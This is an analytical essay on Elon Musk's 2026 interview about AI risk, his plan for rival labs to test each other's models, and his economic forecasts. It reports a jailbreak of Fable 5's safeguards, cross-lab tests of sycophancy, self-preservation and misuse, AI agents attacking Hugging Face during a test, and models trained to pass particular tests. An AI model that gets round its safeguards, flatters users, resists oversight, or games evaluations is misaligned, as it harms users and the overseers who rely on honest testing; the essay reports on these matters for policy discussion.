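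If Musk's odds are spread over ten years, everyone alive would face roughly the risk of one Space Shuttle flight each year. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

The Shuttle's astronauts had volunteered, though. They had trained for years and knew the job was dangerous. If Musk would really board a rocket with those odds, he has an unusual appetite for risk, and he is entitled to it. But that is no guide to how much risk to accept on behalf of 8 billion other people, many of them children, who have not been asked.

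Societies routinely impose risks on people, for instance by building chemical plants near their homes, but they usually require those risks to be much smaller. British safety regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that an industrial site may impose on its neighbours. Musk's figure, spread over ten years, is 100 to 220 times as high.

### Whether to press the button

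Musk's reason for not pressing the stop button was that abundance is "the most likely outcome". Even if he is right, that isn't enough. Surviving is also the most likely outcome of one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, yet hardly anyone would play for money. The chance of dying in that round is about 17%, which is well within Musk's range.

He also compared abundance for all with no abundance at all, as if pressing the button would stop AI permanently. A temporary stop would only delay the benefits. Someone who expects to live another 50 years, and cares only about how many of them are years of abundance, can expect 40 such years if there is a 20% risk of annihilation at the start. If a one-year pause cut the risk to 18%, she could expect 82% of 49 years, or about 40.2. So for her, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points.

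The result of that calculation depends heavily on who is making it. Someone with a terminal illness that AI might cure could die during a one-year pause. A parent who counts their children's lives as well as their own would accept a longer one. The calculation also assumes that researchers would use the year to make AI safer and that nobody would secretly keep developing it, so the case for a pause depends on the same kind of agreement as before.

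Musk has another reason for not stopping, which he didn't give Minton Beddoes in this exchange. In February he said that the United States was certain to go bankrupt unless AI and robots rescued its economy (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*). The national debt was $38.5 trillion, and annual interest, at about $1 trillion, exceeded the military budget. He made much the same argument to Isaacson in October, adding that politicians can't cut spending because every wasteful programme has determined supporters.

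The debt is a good reason to want faster growth, but it doesn't justify accepting a 10 to 20% chance of annihilation, because countries have defaulted many times and recovered.

Musk's stop-button remark doesn't seem to have been a settled view. He said he thought this way only "at times", and later in the interview that he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a day. Late in 2025 he had said he would certainly slow AI down if he could, and two months after the interview he backed a slowdown. Those statements are compatible with the remark if he wants AI to slow down but not stop.

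### His financial interest

The Economist wrote that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", and SpaceX's accounts support this. SpaceX told investors that it could compete for $28.5 trillion of business, 93% of it in AI, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* found that 76% of the company's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026, or $7.72 billion, went on AI. A serious slowdown in AI would leave SpaceX with expensive data centres and much less to sell.

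SpaceX would suffer even if the slowdown hit only its rivals, because Anthropic pays it $15 billion a year for compute under a contract that runs to May 2029. Morningstar calculated that this nearly equals the combined 2025 revenue of SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. Musk can therefore lose the race to build the best model and still make a great deal of money, as long as the race continues.

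Musk's financial interest in AI does not make him wrong. People without such an interest can look at the payoffs and agree that no company can stop AI alone. His interest matters more where listeners have to rely on his judgement, especially about whether the likely benefits justify the risk, because he would receive an unusually large share of those benefits while everyone would bear the risk.

The objection also assumes that his business came before his fatalism. It could have been the other way round, since someone who believed AI was unstoppable might well start an AI company. The dates don't show which came first, because Musk signed the pause letter and incorporated X.AI in the same month.

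## The proposal that rival companies test each other's models

Musk thought he couldn't stop AI, but that people could try to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". When Minton Beddoes asked how, he proposed that the leading AI companies test each other's most advanced models before release. He had already suggested this to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

As Musk described it in The Economist's recording, the scheme has four steps:

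1. The leading companies hold an informal call every week or two to discuss safety and security.
2. Before one of them releases a model far more intelligent than any that exists, it gives its competitors a week or two to test it. They do so through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and reading its answers, so the maker never hands over the model itself.
3. The competitors look for dangers and tell the maker what they find. They can also say that it should delay the release.
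4. If the maker ignores a serious danger, the competitors tell the American or the Chinese government, which can limit the release.

Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part, since several of them are very good. Asked how soon all this had to happen, he said "immediately" and added that six months was a long time.

Musk didn't say whether competitors would publish their warnings or keep them private, or who would decide that a model was far enough ahead to need testing. Kimi K3, which he thought was close to Fable but not better, might not have been reviewed at all.

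The workload could also be heavy. In September, Musk named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the leading Chinese companies and his own company as participants, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). If that makes seven companies and each produces a qualifying model every two months, each company would have to test six rival models in that time, or about one every ten days.

Musk compared the scheme to film ratings, which the American film industry runs itself through the Motion Picture Association. A board of parents at the association rates the films, rather than rival studios. The comparison therefore fits testing by rivals less well than it fits an independent industry body, like the one Hassabis had proposed the week before.

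### Hassabis's alternative

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. Hassabis's version would have independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. It would need a lot of money to hire good people and buy computing power for the tests, and most of that money would come from AI companies.

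Any model that reached benchmark scores set by the body would count as a frontier model. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safety rules. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could offer it in the United States.

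The AI companies would help write the first tests. Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own secret tests later, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. He also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

| | Musk | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Rival companies | A new body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories |
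| Time before release | A week or two | Up to 30 days |
| Which models | Those "far more intelligent" than any that exist | Those that reach set benchmark scores |
| If the tests find a danger | Rivals tell a government if the maker does nothing | Eventually, no release in the United States |
| Chinese companies | Test others and submit to tests | Could face the same tests as American ones |
| Start | Immediately | Before the end of 2026 |

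The end-of-year target comes from Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Musk's scheme could start sooner because the testers are already employed and have the computers and skills they need. Hassabis's proposed watchdog would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, but its staff wouldn't be working for a competitor of the company they were judging.

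Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed Hassabis's idea. Bloomberg reported three days after the essay that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two former government AI officials and a policy researcher. Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that he had called the essay a good starting point for discussion. The two plans are compatible because companies could test each other's models while the permanent body is being set up.

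### What Amazon did

As evidence that his proposal could work, Musk cited the government forcing Fable 5 offline in June. He said that nobody in government had worked out that Mythos posed a cybersecurity risk, but that Amazon had, and had called the White House. He described this as "literally what just occurred".

He was right that the warning came from Amazon, but Anthropic already knew of the risk and had held Mythos back in April because of it. In June, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

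*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gave the fullest account. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, two days after Fable 5's release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and also told him that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

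This account, in which the warning was almost accidental, comes from people familiar with Amazon, who have a reason to make it sound innocent. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies called too. Axios didn't name the other companies, which may have been worried customers or rivals happy to see Fable gone.

Musk's scheme allows a company to go to the government only if the model's maker does nothing about the danger. Whether Anthropic did nothing is in dispute. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen only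 minor findings and that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern.

Anthropic later tested the jailbreak on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an earlier Kimi model, could find the same software flaws Fable had found for Amazon. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

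Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that users would get the model back the next day, after almost three weeks without it.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and that officials were already upset that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China.

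The episode supports Musk's view that outsiders can find faults quickly. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and Amazon still found a way round them within two days. But the episode also exposes a weakness in his plan. Musk wants rivals to do the testing because officials don't understand frontier models well enough to judge them, yet those same officials have to decide who is right when a rival says a model is dangerous and its maker disagrees.

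Anthropic is drafting one remedy with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily people can learn the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure, because free or weaker models could already do the same. An agreed scale would give officials a better basis for decisions than the opinions of two competitors.

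### What companies already shared

The regular calls Musk proposed would partly duplicate the work of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that Musk's company was not a member in July, and that the members don't give each other unreleased models. The early access Musk proposed would therefore be new.

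It isn't clear whether Musk's company had ever applied to join the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Membership* page lists the ability to build frontier AI and "a proven commitment to AI safety and security" as requirements. Grok's record might have made the second requirement hard to meet.

The closest precedent for the tests themselves is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. They wanted to find problems their own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Each used the other's models through an API, much as Musk suggests, and both published their results on 27 August.

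Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, help people do harm or act to preserve themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic was worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 might help with misuse, but found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, about as well behaved as its own. All the models except o3 told users what they wanted to hear to some degree. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were good at putting their developer's instructions ahead of a user's. Anthropic's models also often refused to answer when unsure, while OpenAI's answered more often and made more things up.

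These findings were useful, and each company let the other criticise it in public. But the companies tested only models already on sale, so neither could delay the other's launch by finding a fault or learn what the other was about to release. Musk's scheme would tempt companies to do both.

The American government was also getting early access to some models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let officials examine unreleased models. Later that month OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the new model to approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't expect such previews to become standard practice. Anthropic, which had just spent almost three weeks without its best product, promised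 to give officials earlier access to its models and provide staff to help test them.

### Would rivals tell the truth?

Musk mainly argues that "competitors can keep each other honest". He says they have the skill to find faults in a model and will readily point them out. In September he added that companies overlook their own mistakes, as authors do when they proofread their own books. According to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he also worried that developers were training models to pass particular tests without making them safer. That would be harder to do if several companies ran different tests.

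This is plausible, but a company that gains from finding faults in a rival's model also gains from exaggerating small ones. It has reason to issue a warning that could delay the rival's launch by a month, even when the danger is slight.

Warnings would be much less useful if testers wanted to delay their rivals' models. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. An honest but imperfect tester warns about nine of the dangerous models and, by mistake, nine of the 90 safe ones. Half of its warnings are correct, so a government should take each one seriously. A tester that wants to cause delays warns about the same nine dangerous models and 45 of the safe ones. Only one in six of its warnings is correct, so officials will either delay many safe models or learn to ignore the warnings.

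Asking more rivals to test a model doesn't solve this, because they would all benefit from the same delay. Requiring testers to show exactly what they did, so that others could repeat it, would help more. The parties to the Fable dispute could all reproduce Amazon's jailbreak, but they disagreed about how much it mattered.

The opposite danger is that companies go easy on each other. Every tester will soon have its own model tested by the others, so a company that reports a rival can expect the rival to be strict in return. That might be enough to make them lenient without any agreement. If they warned about only three of the ten dangerous models and none of the safe ones, every warning would be correct, but seven dangerous models would go on sale with rival companies' apparent approval. Regular calls would make it easier for the companies to reach an understanding, and could also get them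 into trouble under antitrust law.

Some of the testers also have a financial stake in each other's success. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). SpaceX could therefore hurt its own largest AI customer by issuing a damaging report on Anthropic. Amazon's behaviour is encouraging, though, because its chief executive raised the alarm even though the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

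Minton Beddoes asked whether Altman would think that Musk was going to "nick all his ideas". Musk answered that competitors would only test the model, not take possession of it. This arrangement would protect the model's files, but a company needs only API access to copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

By September Musk had a better answer, which was to check the testers' logs for signs of distillation. Distillation usually takes many requests, so it should be visible there. He also suggested that companies publish their testing tools. But the logs wouldn't show whether a tester had noticed the new model's strengths and changed its own plans. The companies furthest behind would learn the most this way, and Musk had admitted that his company was behind Anthropic.

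Chinese participation makes the copying problem harder. The order of 12 June would have required Anthropic to get the US government's permission before letting an engineer at Moonshot test Fable. The government has since lifted that order, but officials took a model offline partly because they feared Chinese access, so they are unlikely to welcome a plan that gives Chinese companies the next one before the public gets it.

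Even honest testers would miss models that a company uses only internally. Musk believed that Anthropic had Mythos ready in February, two months before any partner received it and four months before the public could use Fable. A test a week or two before release would have come after months of possible use inside the company. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies often run internal models without the safeguards they add for the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, which a review tied to release wouldn't cover. Hassabis's proposed review has the same gap. Musk's regular calls might help a little, if companies were willing to discuss unannounced models.

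### Altman and Amodei

The plan depends on cooperation between people who, as Minton Beddoes told Musk, constantly insult each other on social media. Musk said he was "not a fan" of Altman. His complaint, which he called legitimate, was that he had given money to a non-profit that was supposed to publish its technology and belong to the world, and it had become an $800 billion company that kept its technology secret. He also said that Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they didn't trust Altman.

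Musk was much kinder about Amodei, whom he called "a very principled person". He had once called Anthropic's work "misanthropic and evil", but Zimmermann reported that on 9 July he admitted he had been "clearly wrong" about the company. By then Anthropic was paying SpaceX for computing capacity. Musk may have changed his mind because Fable was so good, but the payments probably helped too.

When asked, Musk said he could work with people he disliked. "At the end of the day, if we have to talk, we'll talk," he said, and they could set aside their differences "for the good of the world". He had talked to Hassabis and guessed that he would talk to Amodei. He didn't say that he had proposed the idea to Altman, whose company would have to take part for the scheme to be of much use.

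### What happened by December

Musk repeated the proposal on 15 September, eight weeks after the interview, at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. He said it could begin at once, without a meeting of the United Nations. By early December the companies had announced neither the regular calls nor any exchange of unreleased models. They may have talked privately, but that would give the public little reason to trust the results.

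No one announced that Musk's company had joined the Frontier Model Forum, either. A week after the interview, the company joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a new group of about 35 organisations that includes Nvidia and Microsoft. According to Basenor's *xAI Joins Open Secure AI Alliance*, the members plan to build and share open tools for making AI safer. That plan fits Musk's suggestion that companies publish their testing tools, but joining the alliance didn't commit anyone to let rivals test a model.

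Hassabis's idea got further. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). His essay had prompted the talks. Musk's company was not among the three.

Anthropic and OpenAI were meanwhile giving more work to outside evaluators, who don't sell competing models. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) revealed that the two companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. If they were that worried about evaluators who don't compete with them, they would have been far more reluctant to show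 an unreleased model to Musk.

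## Abundance, falling prices and the end of money by 2036

Musk's main reason for not wanting to stop AI was the abundance he expected from it. He told Minton Beddoes that anyone would be able to have "anything they can think of", and soon added that "money won't matter in 2036". In The Economist's recording he gave his reasons in pieces, over about half an hour. Put together, they form a chain:

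1. AI does the mental work, and vast numbers of humanoid robots let it do the physical work too, which gives a "quasi-infinite economy".
2. People no longer have to work.
3. The Treasury sends everyone cheques, which provide a "universal high income".
4. The output of goods and services grows faster than the supply of money, so prices fall.
5. Machines make more than anyone could consume, so people have no use for money.

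He compared work in this future to gardening. The shop's tomatoes are plumper, he said, but some people grow their own anyway, and their dinner guests appreciate it. (Gizmodo objected that home-grown tomatoes often taste better.)

It is reasonable to expect prices to fall if output grows as fast as Musk thinks. But falling prices don't imply the end of money, and he said little about who would get what the robots make.

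### From "long term" to 2036

Musk had made versions of this argument for months, with a vaguer date. On 30 November 2025 the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath released a podcast in which Musk said that "long term" money "disappears as a concept", according to The Singju Post's transcript (2025). He expected work to become optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in 10 or 15. He also guessed that within about three years output would be growing faster than the money supply, which would make prices fall overall (deflation).

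In April 2026 Musk posted that federal cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, and that "there will not be inflation" (Reason, *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, 2026). In June he told Peter Diamandis, who runs the XPrize Foundation, that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future". The clip came out the day before SpaceX's shares began trading (Rogelberg, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*, 2026). Ten days later Musk wrote that in an economy run by AI "we will desperately be fighting deflation" (Miami Herald, *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*).

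In less than eight months, Musk's forecast for the end of money went from "long term" to ten years away. AI had improved a great deal in that time, but Musk didn't say what persuaded him to name a year.

### How prices could fall

Minton Beddoes told Musk that if the Treasury just issued cheques, "you're going to have inflation". He replied that inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". If output rose by "a thousand percent", he said, the government could create a lot of money and prices would still fall, as long as money grew by less than output.

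Economists express this relationship with the quantity equation:

money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar. Each side of the equation equals total spending in a year, so the two sides always match. Dividing by output gives:

prices = money × velocity ÷ output

This is Musk's ratio with velocity added. Strictly, the ratio gives the level of prices, and inflation is how fast that level rises.

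A rise of 1,000% means 11 times as much output. Musk didn't say how much money the government would create, so suppose the money supply grows to eight times its old size. If velocity stays the same, prices fall by 27%, to 8/11 of their old level. Over ten years that is about 3% a year. If the government created no money, prices would fall by 91%.

Musk is therefore right that creating money needn't cause inflation, and that prices can fall in a booming economy. From the mid-1870s to the mid-1890s, American prices fell by 1 to 2% a year while the economy grew quickly.

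His version leaves out velocity, which roughly halved in the United States between the late 1990s and 2020. *Will Money Matter in an Economy That Is Significantly More Productive?*, the libertarian Mises Institute's direct reply to the interview, similarly objected that prices also depend on how much money people want to hold. People who expect prices to fall have a reason to delay buying. If such delays reduced velocity by a fifth in the example above, prices would fall by 42% instead of 27%.

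On the other hand, people who believed that money would be useless in 2036 would hurry to spend it while shops still accepted it. Money would change hands faster, and prices would rise. People who believed both of Musk's predictions, that prices will fall and that money will stop mattering, would therefore have reasons both to delay spending and to hurry it.

Deflation also isn't inevitable, even with very fast growth. Musk told Kamath that the government wouldn't be able to increase the money supply as fast as output. But he told Minton Beddoes that creating money only means changing a number in a database, and a database can hold any number. With 11 times the output, the government could keep prices level by increasing the money supply to 11 times its size. It would need about 13 times to meet the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target. Lasting deflation would mean that officials had created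 too little money, or that people were hoarding what they received.

This may be why many commentators expect something milder. Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’...*, found that they generally thought AI would cause disinflation, in which prices still rise but more slowly. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who studies basic income, called the prediction of no inflation in Musk's April post possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

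### What falling prices do to debts

Musk believes AI can rescue America from its national debt. In December 2026 he was still saying that only "superintelligence robots" could save the country from "total societal collapse" (Welch, 2026, *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*). But as Fortune (2026) pointed out, deflation increases the real burden of debt, because borrowers repay with dollars worth more than the ones they borrowed.

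In the example, a 27% fall in prices would raise the real value of each dollar of debt by about 38%. The government could easily cope with that because total spending in the economy would be eight times as high. Even modest taxes would bring in far more dollars than before, while existing debts would be the same in dollars.

A family with a mortgage could be much worse off. If a worker's pay fell by 27% along with prices, the monthly payment would take a much bigger share of it, and a worker who had lost their job would have to pay it from the Treasury's cheque. In *马斯克与《经济学人》主编谈了90分钟*, an article about the interview, the Chinese economist 席 (2026) likewise wrote that AI's productivity doesn't reduce anyone's mortgage.

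America's long deflation in the 19th century was hard on farmers, who had borrowed to buy land and then had to sell their crops for less each year. In 1896 many of them backed William Jennings Bryan for president because he promised to put more money into circulation. He lost, but his campaign shows that falling prices can make people very angry even when the economy is growing.

### Elevenfold growth

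Musk used the thousand percent as an illustration and gave no period for it. If output is to grow that much by 2036, when he says money won't matter, the growth rate has to be:

11^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 27% a year

No large economy has ever grown that fast for ten years. China averaged about 10% a year in its fastest decades.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how much difference AI could make. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. In their model, as computers improve, machines take over the tasks one by one, starting with those that need the least computing.

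The outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If some tasks always remain too hard for them, output and wages can both keep rising at about the same pace as in rich countries over the past century. If there is a limit to how hard human work gets, machines eventually do all of it, and growth becomes much faster. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's summary of the model, puts growth at about 2% a year in the first case and 18% in the second.

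| Growth a year | Example | Output after ten years | Time to reach 11 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Rich countries' usual pace | 1.2 times | 121 years |
| 10% | China in its fastest decades | 2.6 times | 25 years |
| 18% | Korinek and Suh, with all work automated | 5.2 times | 14.5 years |
| 27% | Musk's illustration, if it takes ten years | 11 times | 10 years |

Musk's figure is well above what Korinek and Suh got even when they assumed that machines could do everything. They worked out what would follow from that assumption, but took their dates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton rather than predicting the timing themselves. Hinton guessed in 2023 that AI able to do all human tasks was 5 to 20 years away.

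Growth could be faster than 18%. When Korinek and Suh also let machines do research, AI speeds up the invention of better technology, and growth can keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. AI computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than 27%.

But most goods need several inputs at once. A house takes land, timber, wiring and planning permission, so free architectural work wouldn't get it built much sooner. Korinek and Suh assume that tasks depend on each other in this way, and find that a shortage of something machines can't make more of, such as minerals, can slow or even stop growth. Growth of 27% a year is therefore possible in principle, but for Musk to be right, mines, power stations and building sites would have to grow roughly as fast as software.

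### Would money stop mattering?

The Mises Institute asked why anyone would need a cheque if money didn't matter. Musk has a fair answer. He told Minton Beddoes that people would still need money "between now and then", so the cheques would be for the years before 2036.

The bigger difficulty is that falling prices don't make money irrelevant. If all prices fell by 27%, a rent of $2,000 a month would fall to about $1,450, and the tenant would still have to pay it. Even the 91% fall, with no new money, would leave a rent of about $180. Someone with today's income could easily pay that, but incomes would change too.

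Musk had a better argument on Kamath's podcast. He said that money is really a system for "labor allocation", a way to get other people to do things. A trillion dollars is no use on a desert island, because there is nobody there to pay. If robots did all the work, there would be nobody to pay anywhere, and so no need for money. (In the same conversation he described his plan to turn X into a more efficient "money database".)

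Besides paying workers, though, money also determines who gets the things that not everyone can have. Even if robots could build any number of houses, only some would fit on a given beach. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless*, a response to an earlier version of Musk's forecast, listed land, location, status and political influence among the things that would stay scarce. 席 added energy, good medical care and people's time, and warned that the prices of scarce things could go up if everyone received more money.

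Suppose a household spends $70 of every $100 on things that robots can make and $30 on rent. Robots then cut the price of those things by 90%, and rents double because everyone has more to spend on a good location. The same purchases now cost $67, with $7 going to the things robots make and $60 to rent. Prices have fallen, as Musk predicts, by a third overall. But rent has risen from 30% of the household's spending to about 90%, and where it can live depends on money even more than before.

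Somebody would also have to decide what the robots did. A robot building a hospital can't build a rocket at the same time, and prices are one way to choose between them. The Mises Institute argued that money becomes more necessary as production gets more complex, because businesses can't work out what is worth making without prices. A good enough AI might do that planning without prices, but it would still need some way to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

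Musk partly accepted that scarcity would persist. He told Kamath that power generation would probably become the "de facto currency", since nobody can create energy by passing a law. If people used energy to pay for things, it would be money. Kamath objected that Musk's solar-powered satellites would make energy abundant too, and Musk answered that "you can't really store wealth".

Musk's own life is evidence against the idea that people will have all they want. He has more than a trillion dollars and wants a city on Mars, which would need an enormous amount of metal, fuel and electricity. He also told Minton Beddoes that control over the direction of his companies is almost the only thing his wealth gives him. Robots can't make that control abundant, because two people can't both have the final say in SpaceX.

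A weaker version of the claim is much more plausible. On this reading, Musk meant that money would matter less for getting the basics of life. People in rich countries hardly think about the price of salt, and they could come to think as little about the price of food, clothes and transport. Whether that happened by 2036 would depend on the growth rate, and housing would probably be the last of the basics to become that cheap.

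### What happens to wages

Minton Beddoes asked how people who lost their jobs would live. Musk compared them with the clerks who once filled whole buildings, calculating interest on bank accounts by hand. Computers took over that job, and hardly anyone would want it back.

But the clerks could move to other work, because the machines that replaced them could only do sums. Musk expects AI to do any job better than any person. He admitted that the transition would be "a bumpy road" and that change was now much faster.

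Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who has advised India's prime minister, thinks Musk is wrong about jobs because every big technology so far has created new kinds of work, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* (2026). A good counterargument from Korinek and Suh is that new jobs tend to be new combinations of old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI, for instance, involves deciding what you want, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did long before AI. A machine that could do every such task could do the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

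In their model, wages rise at first, because automation makes the economy more productive. Later they fall, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages can collapse even before machines can do everything. They can also recover, if AI quickly takes over many jobs and then takes long enough to automate the hard ones.

People might keep some jobs because others want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough such jobs, wages could keep growing. Musk's example of a gardener is similar, although he was describing a hobby rather than a paid job.

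### Paying for the cheques

To replace lost wages, Musk said "the treasury should just simply issue people checks". Sanyal said that universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". Sanyal is right at today's level of output, since paying $100,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $27 trillion, nearly nine-tenths of annual US output.

Payments funded by new money could be much larger in the economy Musk imagines. Americans hold roughly $22 trillion in cash and bank accounts. If output grew by 27% in a year and money kept changing hands at the same rate, the money supply could also grow by 27%, or about $6 trillion, without raising prices. Shared equally, the new money would give each adult $22,000 in the first year with no tax. If the growth continued, the cheque would reach about $190,000 by the tenth year. With growth of 2%, the first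 cheque would be about $1,600.

Musk's case is stronger than his critics allow, because newly created money could pay for a high income by 2036 if output grew as fast as in his illustration. But the calculation is generous to him in assuming that the government gets all the new money. Commercial banks create most of it when they make loans, so the government could have it all only if the banks stopped. The plan would also fail badly if the Treasury sent out the large cheques before the growth arrived. People would have far more money to spend on about the same amount of goods, and prices would jump, as Minton Beddoes warned.

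### Who owns the robots

Early in the interview, Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would sell humanoid robots or keep them and sell what they made. Musk talked about control of AI instead and never returned to the question. The answer matters to everyone else because millions of people and businesses could earn money from the robots if Tesla sold them, while a few shareholders could own a large part of the world's production if Tesla kept them.

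In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start by explaining why owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, haven't already ended up with everything. A hammer needs a hand to hold it, so when owners buy more hammers than there are hands, each extra hammer earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Owners in rich countries have therefore received only about 20 to 40% of national income, and workers the rest.

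Once machines can do all the work without people operating them, their owners can keep adding more machines without having to share the proceeds with workers, and the owners' share of income approaches 100%.

Ownership is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 some 42% owned no shares. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits, and above 0.9 for shares. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push the figure for incomes to about 0.95; the highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63, in 2014. They conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital, or on the income from it, could prevent extreme inequality.

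Minton Beddoes asked Musk twice about higher taxes. He said that he had already paid more tax than anyone in history, that he would probably pay "many trillions" more, and that he was fine with that. He estimated that tax takes about 45% of what he gets from his stock options and that the government will take roughly half of the rest when he dies, leaving about a quarter.

At those rates he would have to make $4 trillion to pay $3 trillion in tax. His fortune in June was about $1.1 trillion, according to Rogelberg, so he seems to expect to become several times richer, even though he thinks the dollar will soon be irrelevant. His tax bill may also turn out to be lower than those rates suggest. American law generally taxes a gain on shares only when the owner sells them, so a fortune can grow for decades untaxed, and anything he leaves to charity is exempt from estate tax.

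She then asked about giving ordinary people a share of the profits. She mentioned Alaska's state fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money, and Trump accounts, the new investment accounts for American children. Musk said he had taken SpaceX public partly to let ordinary people own a piece of it, since a private company can have only a few thousand shareholders. Then he went back to how much tax he pays.

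He had a point about SpaceX. Trammell and Patel had used xAI as an example of a company that the sultan of Oman could invest in but an ordinary American saver couldn't. After the listing, anyone with a brokerage account could. But being allowed to buy shares does little for people with no savings, who would depend most on their wages. 席 suggested that pension funds and public funds should own part of the machine economy on everyone's behalf. Musk's rival Sam Altman has also lost enthusiasm for basic income and now prefers "collective ownership", according to Rogelberg.

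### If the politics permits

Minton Beddoes was willing to believe in abundance, but she was "really hung up" on how to reach it when politics was so angry. She suggested that frightened voters might elect a far-left government, which would nationalise AI companies and raise taxes until the economy crumbled. Musk agreed there was some risk. When she asked what governments should do now, he returned to his plan for AI companies to check each other's models, which would not help people who had lost their jobs.

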